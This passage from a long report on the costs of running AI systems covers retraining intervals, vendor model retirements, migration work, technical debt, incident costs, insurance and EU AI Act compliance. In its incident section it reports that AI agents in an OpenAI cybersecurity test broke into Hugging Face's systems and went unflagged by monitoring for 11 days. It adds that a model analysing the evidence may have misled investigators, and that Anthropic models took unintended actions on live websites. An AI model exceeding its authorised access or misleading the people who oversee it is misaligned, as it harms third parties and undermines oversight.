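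A small hospital can't reduce its monitoring work in proportion to its size, because the precision of a test depends on how many records the clinicians read. It may also have too few records. A hospital that treats five sepsis patients a month needs two and a half years to collect 150 cases, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

Answering alarms does take less time at a smaller hospital. If the model raises a false alarm for 2% of patients each day, a hospital with 500 patients has ten false alarms a day. If each takes a nurse ten minutes, and nurses cost $60 an hour, the hospital spends $36,500 a year on false alarms. A hospital with 25 patients would spend about $1,800. In this example, the large hospital spends more on one model's false alarms than on checking the model's accuracy, while almost all of the small hospital's monitoring spending goes to checking accuracy.

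On these assumptions, the hospitals least able to afford local monitoring are small, independent ones with thin surpluses and no data analysts of their own. If ten similar hospitals in a group shared one set of tests, each would pay $2,600 for a model's first year instead of $26,000, and together they would collect cases ten times as fast. A fault at one site, such as a laboratory recording measurements in different units, could still go unnoticed in the pooled results, so each hospital would also need a short check of its own data.

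A small hospital that can't share the work of monitoring could use fewer models and check them properly. Before buying a model, it should compare the expected benefit with the full cost, including monitoring. The Department of Veterans Affairs made a similar judgement when it retired its tool for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts.

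## What does it cost to keep a system working as data, models and code change?

When monitoring shows that a model has become less accurate, its owner can pay to replace it or accept more errors. A short calculation gives a first estimate of the retraining interval that best balances the money wasted by retraining every week against the errors that accumulate without retraining.

### How often to retrain

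The claims agency can retrain the small model that sorts incoming claims by type. Each retraining costs R dollars for new labelled examples, computing and the tests that follow. Between retrainings, drift causes more claims to reach the wrong examiner. Suppose drift costs the agency nothing when the model is newly trained, and its weekly cost then rises by s dollars every week. After t weeks, drift costs the agency s × t dollars a week.

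If the agency retrains every T weeks, the losses between one retraining and the next add up to sT²/2, an average of sT/2 a week. Its average weekly cost, K, is therefore:

K = R/T + sT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of retraining over more weeks but leaves the agency with an older model on average. The total is lowest where its rate of change, −R/T² + s/2, equals zero. That gives:

T = √(2R/s), at which K = √(2Rs)

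With R = $20,000 and s = $500, the best interval is about nine weeks and the total is about $4,470 a week.

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining, per week | Loss from drift, per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 9 | $2,222 | $2,250 | $4,472 |
| 13 | $1,538 | $3,250 | $4,788 |
| 26 | $769 | $6,500 | $7,269 |
| 52 | $385 | $13,000 | $13,385 |

At the best retraining interval, the agency would spend as much on retraining as it would lose to errors, about $116,000 a year each. A retraining budget would include only the first amount.

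The rule works well even with rough estimates. An interval twice or half the ideal length costs only 25% more. Because of the square root, the agency could overestimate s by a factor of four and the interval would be off by only a factor of two, so it would still pay only 25% more.

More importantly, the rule assumes that drift is steady, that the cost of retraining is constant, and that each new model starts with no loss and enters use at once. If training and approval take two weeks, the new model is two weeks out of date when it enters use. This delay adds 2 × $500 = $1,000 to each week's cost, but it doesn't change the best retraining interval.

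The rule doesn't work for sudden changes. If a court ruling immediately added $5,000 a week in errors, waiting eight weeks for the next scheduled retraining would cost $40,000, twice the price of retraining. The agency should instead retrain as soon as it has enough examples decided under the new law.

### What experiments on retraining found

An owner can retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm rather than on a schedule. Detectors such as the widely used ADWIN test for a statistically significant difference between recent and earlier data or errors, but they do not account for the cost of retraining.

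*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) adds the cost of retraining to the decision about when to retrain. Its Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm, CARA, estimates how much an old model is losing on the questions its users ask. For example, an estate agent whose customers all want mansions gains little from retraining a price model when only the prices of studio flats have changed. CARA expresses the cost of retraining in wrong answers, so the owner has to decide how many errors one retraining is worth. It then uses past data to find the level of loss at which retraining would have kept the total cost lowest. A second version adds up the loss over time, and a third retrains on a fixed schedule.

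On records of Australian electricity prices, CARA's main version cost on average 8% more than the best strategy chosen with hindsight, while ADWIN cost 286% more. CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for ADWIN. CARA was more accurate than the detectors only where retraining was cheap, although the paper's abstract lists better accuracy among its advantages. Across all the retraining costs tested, CARA saved money by accepting more errors, with an average accuracy of 68% on the electricity data and 66% on a dataset of forest types, compared with 72% and 80% for ADWIN.

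A much simpler rule, which retrains when the estimated loss in the current period exceeds the cost of retraining, did nearly as well. On the electricity data, it came within 11% of the hindsight strategy, and never retraining came within 17%. An owner should therefore try simple rules on past data before building anything elaborate.

CARA assumes that the data change little from one period to the next. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, dropped that assumption and forecast how accurate the current model and its possible replacements would be. They describe the trade-off with one ratio:

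α = R / (e × N)

Here e is the cost of a wrong prediction and N is the number of predictions in each period. If an error costs $50 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month, a $20,000 retraining gives α = 0.04. To break even, the new model's monthly reductions in error rate must add up to four percentage points while it is in use, for example one point a month for four months.

The method fits a simple regression to the accuracy of a few earlier models. It recommends retraining if the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost is lower with a new model than with the old one. It had the lowest combined cost on six of the seven datasets, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a dataset of fake reviews. CARA narrowly beat it on flight delays. When the cost of retraining was low, the method retrained 2.5 times on the electricity data and cost 16% more than the hindsight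 strategy. When the cost of retraining was high, it almost never retrained, and its total cost was nearly the lowest possible.

Regol and colleagues also prove that at most T − √(α/L) retrainings can be worthwhile in T periods, where L is the most that one more period of new data can change the error rate. If L is one percentage point a month, this limit rules out retraining over a year only when α exceeds 1.21. In the example above, retraining would have to cost more than $605,000, so the limit rules it out only in extreme cases.

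Unlike the two studies above, *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) included the delay between deciding to retrain and using the new model. It simulated 3,933 runs, each with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and a drift that began halfway through. The table gives average accuracy after the drift for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Data | Fixed schedule | Retrain when errors pass a threshold | ADWIN | Never retrain |
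|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network attacks | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The threshold rule did worse because 66–77% of its retrainings happened before the drift began, in response to random noise. ADWIN often failed to detect gradual drift. The schedule lost its lead when the data alternated between two patterns, though the difference was too small to be conclusive.

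On the artificial data with sudden drift, a long delay unexpectedly raised the threshold rule's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%. The rule couldn't start another retraining while one was in progress, so it still had part of its allowance left when the drift came. With scheduled retraining, a delay slightly longer than the interval wastes part of the allowance. If retraining takes 520 steps and is scheduled every 500, the system skips every other retraining and carries out only about 10 of the 20 allowed.

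Results differ on whether scheduled retraining works better than retraining triggered by a detector. CARA's scheduled version cost less than both detectors on all three real datasets that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used. In tests by Regol and colleagues, however, the ADWIN detector at its stricter setting beat that version on six of seven datasets. Dasari counted retrainings but didn't price them, so his results don't show which approach is cheaper. The agency could start with the nine-week schedule, add a retraining after any known change in the law, and use its own past claims to test whether a detector would have done better.

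Dasari's largest saving came from avoiding full retraining. When the model adjusted slightly after every case, none of the 54 comparisons showed a meaningful difference between strategies, including never retraining. However, he used a simple linear model and assumed that the right answer arrived immediately. Updating after every case could suit the sorting model, because an examiner who receives the wrong type of claim passes it on within days, but it wouldn't suit a model that predicts appeal outcomes, which take months to arrive. The agency would also have to test a model that keeps changing.

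### When the vendor changes the model

The agency rents the large language model that drafts its recommendations, so the vendor decides when that model changes. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed model versions sold through the OpenRouter marketplace from 2024 to 2026. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. By the announcement, a leading version's share of revenue had fallen to a fortieth of its peak, so the vendor had little to gain by keeping it.

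An agency that adopted each version on its release day would face three forced replacements in five years, after 16, 32 and 48 months. If it waited four months before adopting each one, it would face four. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pace at Verint, a customer-service software company that has had to replace models roughly every 12 months in every product built on them.

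*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down one image model on 1 December, almost exactly six months later. A provider can also retire several models at once. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email copied to its developer forum, lists at least seven models that the company planned to shut down on 23 July 2026.

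Vendors sometimes change model services without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Its results table for five providers shows 0.9 to 2.2 detected changes per service per year. These rates are based on only 25 changes, and a detected change may not affect users. Each check requests one token and examines the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. The method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods, but it works only if the vendor provides the probabilities.

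A cheap check can show when the agency should run its full tests, but not whether behaviour has become worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

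It also cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. This complicates any comparison of versions. In the earlier example of *RADE*'s measure, an update changed the outcome of 15 out of 500 saved claims, or 3%, which ordinary variation could explain. The agency should therefore run the old version twice, while it is still available, to learn how much its answers vary without an update.

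### Why a better model still needs testing

A newer model can score higher on average and still fail at tasks the old one handled. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to successive versions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times per model. Some upgrades raised the overall score by up to 7.3 percentage points, yet the new version did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. A similar test of the agency's 200 cases, with 50 attempts per case on each of two versions, would cost $2,000 at the ten cents a draft assumed earlier.

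Average scores sometimes fall too. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports 40 comparisons between successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores fell in 19 of them, and the average change, up or down, was eight percentage points.

The same problem affects automated judges. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge search results and finds that new versions lose some of their predecessors' abilities. The losses shrank as later versions refined the same model. If a vendor replaces the model behind the agency's judges, the agency has to compare the judges with its experts again, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Otherwise, a change in the scores could come from the judge rather than the assistant.

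The agency also has to revalidate after its own changes, some of which are easy to overlook. Besides new prompts, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists changes to how the system ranks the documents it retrieves and major updates to the document collection.

### What a migration takes

Kim's study gives the broadest evidence on migration work. He searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications away from retired models, and matched 5,139 of these changes to official retirements. Two people checked a sample of 300, and Kim adjusted his estimates for the false matches they found.

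An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs to systems in use and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, although the abstract says that these applications had already started failing. Some of the failures were hard to see, as when one application with a missing model identified every dog as a golden retriever.

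Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. About 14% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API were late after a year's notice, compared with 86% from Claude 3 Haiku after 60 days' notice. But 97% of migrations from a GPT-4 preview model were late even with six months' notice, so owners can't rely on a long notice period to keep them on time and need someone responsible for watching the dates.

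The amount of new code depended on the type of application:

| Type of application | Median lines added |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 63 |
| Looks up documents before answering | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training | 693 |

The number of lines changed is a poor guide to cost. A programmer can change six lines in minutes, but the agency would still have to retest its disability rules. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Many of these projects probably paid little because they skipped most of the checking that a benefits agency would need.

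Two company cases describe that checking. Tursio sells a search tool that turns questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. One new error was treating a column called TIMES_LATE as a date. After the team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The team also wrote 110 new test questions for future migrations.

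At Verint, Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. They tested 11 candidate models and rejected two because they did not follow the required output format, three because they did not clearly improve accuracy, and one because it was too slow. Three people together graded 146 answers by hand to check how far the team could trust its automated judges. The team chose one model, which was cheaper than the old one, for most of the work and a second for processing files.

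Rewriting prompts was essential at Tursio but brought no clear benefit in Verint's tests, probably because the products use the model's output differently. Tursio's software parses the output, so one wrong column name breaks a query. Verint's service gives answers to contact-centre staff, who can still use an answer if its wording changes slightly. The agency's assistant has both kinds of output, because examiners read its summaries but software reads the recommendation field.

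Neither company published its hours or costs. The following estimate for the agency uses illustrative quantities, with staff at $60 an hour as before.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the old model and three candidates | 4 × 200 cases × 8 repeats × $0.10 | $640 |
| Automated grading | 6,400 drafts × 5 judges × $0.01 | $320 |
| Examiners comparing drafts | 150 drafts × 15 minutes | $2,250 |
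| Rewriting prompts | 40 hours | $2,400 |
| Checking the judges again | 5 judges × 50 examples × 10 minutes | $2,500 |
| Privacy, security and contract review | 40 hours | $2,400 |
| Total | | $10,510 |

Three such migrations would cost $31,530 over five years. The first would probably cost the most, because Casey and colleagues note that a team can reuse its hand-graded answers to assess other models. The estimate leaves out the cost of missing the deadline. If the model became unavailable before the replacement was ready, examiners would have to handle every claim without the assistant.

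### Technical debt

In 94% of the migrations Kim studied, developers had to edit source code, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it. If they had kept the name in a settings file, most of the changes would have taken one line. This is a small example of technical debt, the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. Programmers call that extra work "interest" and the work of removing the shortcut "principal".

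Suppose the agency saves 20 hours, or $1,200, by not recording which version of the prompt produced each draft. If it investigates one error a month and each investigation takes five hours longer without that record, the extra work costs $300 a month. After four months, the extra work will have cost as much as the agency saved.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued that machine learning adds several kinds of debt to those of ordinary software. The authors worked at Google. The kinds most relevant to the agency are:

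- Entanglement. The parts of a trained model depend on one another, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) quotes the Google team's summary, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the agency changes its prompt to correct date errors, it also has to retest how the assistant treats medical evidence.
- Data dependencies. The model relies on data that other organisations control. If a hospital stops filling in a field that the model uses, the model may become less accurate although no programmer at the agency has changed anything.
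- Feedback loops. Examiners who trust the assistant may approve its mistakes. If the agency then uses their decisions as correct answers for training or testing, those mistakes become the standard for the next version.
- Surrounding code. The model is a small part of the whole system. As *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises the argument, most of the system consists of configuration, data collection and checking, serving infrastructure and monitoring, all of which need maintenance.

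Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owner. The agency's fraud team might build a report on the sorting model's categories, and the next retraining could break it. In each case, a small change requires a wide retest, which helps explain why the cost of a change depends little on how many lines it contains.

### From counting debt to pricing it

Sculley and colleagues write that "massive ongoing maintenance costs" are common, but they put no price on them. *Technology Ethics in Action* says that, by some estimates, technical debt in machine-learning systems builds up at a rate comparable to that of a high-interest credit card. The comparison is a metaphor from the title of a 2014 paper by Google researchers, and nobody had measured such a rate. The book also says that methods for measuring technical debt were "theoretical at best".

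Later research has mostly counted problems. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched code for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". They compared 159 projects of each of three types:

| Measure | Language-model software | Other machine learning | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
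| Median time before the first one | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time until removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share eventually removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

Software built on language models had about as many admitted shortcuts as other machine-learning software. Both had more than ordinary software, but less than twice as many, whereas an earlier study had found twice as many in machine-learning software. Programmers took some shortcuts because of outside suppliers, such as writing temporary code while waiting for another company to update its software. The first shortcut in a file was especially likely to remain, and programmers removed only 4.2% of these from language-model projects.

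These percentages are approximate. The researchers read 377 of the comments their software had flagged in language-model projects and found that 44% were false alarms. If that rate applied to all the flagged comments in those projects, the true share would be about 2.2% instead of 3.95%. The researchers didn't do the same check for the other two types, so the real differences among the three could be larger, smaller or reversed. The language-model projects were also younger, so debt had less time to build up or be removed.

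Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drew up 34 possible causes of debt and discussed them with nine experienced practitioners in two online sessions. The participants kept 30 causes and rated 24 as highly relevant. The paper calls data preparation the most critical phase because 14 of those 24 causes belong to it. But data preparation had 17 of the original 34 causes, and much of its lead therefore came from how the researchers built the list. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers, who didn't ask them what any problem had cost.

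*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies of algorithm debt, the type of technical debt that comes from using inefficient algorithms. It refines the definition and identifies nine warning signs. An earlier study it cites found that algorithm debt accounted for 5.6–20.7% of the code comments admitting debt in the software frameworks used to build neural networks. Its share of costs could be very different.

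None of this work gives an owner a budget figure. Suppose an engineer finds 100 admitted shortcuts in the agency's code. Removing them all costs $1,500 if each takes 15 minutes to fix, but $96,000 if each takes two working days. The interest is just as uncertain, because clumsy code costs nothing extra if nobody needs to change it. A count also misses the shortcuts that nobody wrote down. Maintenance bills such as IBM's include the interest, but without a breakdown they can't show how much maintenance better engineering would have avoided.

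Engineers can still use the count to decide where to look, since earlier research cited by Selvanayagam and colleagues found that admitted debt predicted later maintenance problems. To estimate what a shortcut costs, the agency could ask its engineers to record the extra time it causes at each change. At $60 an hour, a shortcut that adds ten hours to each of 12 releases a year costs $7,200 a year. A $5,000 repair would pay for itself in a little over eight months, or sooner if the vendor forces additional releases.

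## What do incidents cost, and how do they enter the budget?

Even a well-tested system sometimes fails, and owners can't schedule failures the way they schedule retraining. The budget therefore needs two amounts. The first is the cost of being ready to respond, which the owner pays even in a year when nothing goes wrong. The second is the expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost.

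### What one incident costs the claims agency

Suppose the misread date format in the earlier example led examiners to refuse 50 valid claims a week as late, and the agency took eight weeks to notice. By then it would have wrongly refused 400 claimants. The figures below are illustrative and again assume that agency staff cost $60 an hour.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 hours to trace a run of odd appeals to the assistant | $1,200 |
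| Containment | 10 hours to switch off the feature and check the rest | $600 |
| Investigation | 600 suspect refusals × 10 minutes | $6,000 |
| Repair of the software | 40 hours, plus $240 of test runs and grading | $2,640 |
| Repair of the decisions | 400 claims × 1 hour | $24,000 |
| Notification | 400 letters and calls × 15 minutes | $6,000 |
| Compensation | 400 claimants × $500 | $200,000 |
| Legal cost | 100 hours of an outside lawyer at $300 | $30,000 |
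| Lost service | 4,000 claims handled without the assistant × 10 extra minutes | $40,000 |
| Total | | $310,440 |

Compensation makes up 64% of the total and repairing the software less than 1%. The table excludes the overdue benefits because the agency owed that money anyway.

The costs of investigating the error, correcting the decisions, and notifying and compensating people all grow with the number of people affected. Together they came to $236,000, or $29,500 for each week the error went unnoticed. If a monitor had caught it after two weeks, the agency would have saved $177,000.

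Good records also lower the cost considerably. The table is based on the assumption that software can narrow the search to 600 refusals. If the agency refused 30% of claims and hadn't stored the drafts, examiners would have to reread about 4,600 refusals from those eight weeks, at a cost of $46,000 instead of $6,000.

### The cost of noticing late

METR was slow to detect the theft of its access key in March 2026. Over three weeks, the attackers used model credits that METR values at about $600,000. If they spent the credits at an even rate, the loss was nearly $29,000 a day, and cancelling the key after two days would have limited it to about $57,000.

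METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice sooner. Its own evaluations use so many tokens, and produce so many spurious errors, that heavy traffic looked normal. Its usage dashboard did not show all users the requests the vendor had rejected for exceeding a limit. And because the model developer had given it free credits, METR had no invoice to check, unlike a company that pays for its tokens, and no way to cap spending on the key. The $600,000 is therefore the value of the computing rather than money METR lost.

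The theft also caused work that is not included in the $600,000. METR withdrew the affected researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped a laptop and informed the developer. Calif, an outside security firm, checked METR's findings. METR then added spending alerts where it could and began reviewing any application that its researchers wanted to make public.

A near miss can also be expensive. When METR learned in May that attackers were probing its systems, it turned off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack. It found no sign that the attackers had obtained any non-public data. It has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer, so two incidents with limited consequences have raised its ongoing costs.

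In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Its response included suspending live internet access for internal evaluations as a precaution. The cost depends on how many tests need the live web. If 30 researchers each lost five hours a week to workarounds, at an assumed $200 an hour, the suspension would cost $30,000 a week.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main activity began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool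 did not raise an alert until 19 July, 11 days after the main activity began, and OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. Because of this delay, Hugging Face had to begin responding without knowing who had attacked it.

### What it cost to investigate OpenAI's agents

OpenAI let an outside team of three examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 in model credits. They took no payment, and OpenAI supplied the credits for free.

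The credits paid for AI models to read the evidence, which was about 1,300 very long records of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The credits come to about $308 per record. If a person needed four hours to read each record, at $200 an hour, reading the records alone would cost $1.04 million and take 5,200 hours, or about 43 weeks for three people.

Computing cost far more than labour, the opposite of what happened in the claims agency's tests. Three people working six eight-hour days would total 144 hours, or $28,800 at the same assumed rate. Even if all three had worked full time from the first visit on 29 July until publication on 26 August, their labour would have cost about $96,000.

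Keeping labour costs low made the findings less certain. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, that a version of this model had taken part in the attack, and that the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation". Having people read 100 randomly chosen records to check the model's conclusions would have cost $80,000 on the assumptions above, a fifth of what the team spent on credits.

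The investigation also took three times as long on site as the two days planned. The team returned once to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and to run more experiments, and again because the set of records was incomplete. An owner budgeting for an investigation should allow for return visits, particularly if it has never extracted records of this kind before.

The $400,000 does not include the time OpenAI's staff spent answering questions and collecting data, OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, or anything Hugging Face spent. The team also did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The full cost of investigating the incident must therefore have been higher, but these figures don't show by how much.

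### Compensation and legal claims

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, considered it unclear whether OpenAI would ever do so. The sum is 250 times the outside team's credits, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of the incident's cost because it is a request rather than a measure of damage.

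A lawsuit can be expensive even if the claimant asks for no money. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI says the case has no merit. OpenAI has to pay lawyers whether it wins or loses, and if it loses, it may also have to pay for new controls on its agents.

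Compensation figures are better for public agencies because courts and governments publish them. The best-known case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation, not AI. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across two-week periods and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Anyone with irregular work could therefore appear to have been overpaid.

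The Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* records that the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

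The two settlements total A$587 million, or about A$1,360 for each of the 433,000 people. The government also had to find A$751 million in cash for refunds. Returning that money was not a loss, because the government had no right to it, but an agency that plans only for compensation could run short of cash.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Harsh rules and officials' decisions caused much of the harm, so not all of this cost can be attributed to the model.

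The claims agency's estimate depends heavily on this choice. The estimate uses $500 per claimant, or $200,000 for 400 people. At the Robodebt average, 400 people would receive about A$544,000, and at the Dutch minimum they would receive €12 million. Many Dutch families had to repay years of benefits, which is far worse than a refusal the agency corrects within weeks. But if some of the agency's claimants had lost their homes while they waited, $500 would be much too low.

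### Standing cost and expected loss

To be ready for incidents, the agency might pay $10,000 a year in on-call allowances, $15,000 to keep an outside investigator available, and $9,600 for ten employees to spend two days a year practising. This standing cost of $34,600 is easy to budget because it hardly varies. The agency should not count it again in the cost of each incident.

The expected loss is the sum over all types of incident:

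E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Each p is the chance of one type of incident in a year, and each L is its cost. Suppose the agency faces three types, each of which can happen at most once a year and independently of the others:

| Incident | Chance in a year | Cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error, caught quickly | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| An error like the date-format one | 10% | $310,000 | $31,000 |
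| Thousands of wrongful refusals over several years | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $141,000 |

In most years, the agency loses much less than the expected $141,000. The median loss is $20,000, and in 89% of years the agency loses either that amount or nothing. The largest type of incident accounts for 71% of the expected loss, but there is a 90% chance that the agency will go ten years without one. Its losses over those ten years would average about $41,000 a year, so a finance department that budgeted from its own records would set aside less than a third of the true expected loss.

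The agency also can't determine from its records how likely the largest incident is. Even if the true chance were 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. Raising the assumed chance from 1% to 2% adds $100,000 to the expected loss, more than the other two types of incident contribute together.

A reserve based on percentiles also would not cover the largest incident. In this example, the 90th percentile of the yearly loss is $310,000 and the 95th is $330,000. A reserve of either size would cover the date-format error but only about 3% of a $10 million loss. Saving the expected loss of $141,000 every year would not be enough either, because the agency would need 71 years to accumulate $10 million. It needs to know in advance whether the money would come from an insurer, a central government fund or the agency's budget for other services.

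### What surveys of losses can add

One organisation sees too few large incidents to estimate how often they happen, so it would help to pool the experience of many. EY, a firm that sells advice on managing AI, questioned 975 senior executives in 21 countries for its 2025 *Responsible AI Pulse* survey. Of these, 99% reported that their organisations had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY put the average loss at $4.4 million.

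The sample is large enough that chance would move the percentages by only about three points. The choice of respondents and the definition of a loss are bigger problems. All the organisations had yearly revenue above $1 billion, so the average is a poor guide to a small deployer's losses. The risks behind the losses included breaches of AI regulations and biased outputs, but also setbacks to sustainability goals, which few owners would record as an incident. The amounts are also executives' estimates rather than audited accounts. Multiplying 99% by $4.4 million to set a budget would treat this mixture as the cost of a well-defined event.

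IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* has a narrower definition and a more detailed accounting method. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and published the work. The average breach cost $4.44 million:

| Part of the cost | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | $1.47 million | 33% |
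| Lost business | $1.38 million | 31% |
| Response after the breach | $1.20 million | 27% |
| Notification | $0.39 million | 9% |

These shares can help an owner check that its own estimate hasn't left out a category, but not work out how likely an incident is, because every organisation in the sample had already had one. Only 13% of them, about 78 organisations, reported a breach involving an AI model or application. The average also leaves out the very largest breaches, which IBM analyses separately, so it is little help in estimating the rare losses that dominated the agency's example.

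A data breach also differs from a wrong decision. The date-format error exposed nobody's records, so it would not appear in IBM's study however many people it harmed. The agency would learn more about its own type of failure from other benefits agencies' records of how many decisions they had to reopen, how long each error lasted and what they paid per person.

### When insurance or a contract moves the cost

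Insurance usually raises the average cost slightly but reduces large, unexpected losses. Suppose the agency buys a policy for $60,000 a year that pays up to $2 million per incident after the agency pays the first $50,000. The insurer would pay nothing for the small error, $260,000 for one like the date-format error and $2 million for the largest. Its expected payment is $46,000 a year.

The agency's expected loss falls from $141,000 to $95,000 a year, but the premium brings its average annual cost to $155,000, which is $14,000 more than before. In return, the date-format error would cost it $50,000 instead of $310,000. The largest incident would still cost it $8 million, and the policy might pay nothing if it excluded AI systems or wrongful decisions. The agency should therefore check each incident on its list against the policy before it removes anything from the budget.

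The agency may recover less from the model vendor under their contract than it expects. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $50,000, the agency can recover at most 16% of the cost of the date-format error. It might recover nothing if the vendor blamed the agency's prompt. The agency could ask for a higher cap, but the vendor would probably charge for it. The agency would then have to compare that charge with the expected recovery, as it would with an insurance premium.

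People outside the contract depend on the law to recover their losses. Liu reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley suggested making developers liable for damage their systems cause, which he summarised as "if you break it, you pay for it". Such a rule could move costs from a victim like Hugging Face to a developer like OpenAI. It would be harder to apply to the claims assistant, because the vendor supplied the model, the agency wrote the prompt and an examiner signed the refusal.

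## What do regulators expect compliance to cost?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires testing, records and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for benefits. Companies must pay for this work before any harm occurs, whereas liability rules make them pay afterwards. Officials estimated the cost of the work before they proposed the law in April 2021, so their figures are modelled.

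The European Commission based its impact assessment on a study it commissioned from CEPS, a Brussels research institute, and two consulting firms. The study estimates that compliance costs €29,277 per system, while the Commission estimates €6,000–7,000. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn readers to treat the two documents as separate sources, because the Commission left out some costs that the study counted.

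### From minutes of work to a cost per system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for pricing administrative work. It listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the minutes for each with the help of German government tables, and multiplied the total by an average wage of €32 an hour. The tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977. It then added €12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time post, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for software.

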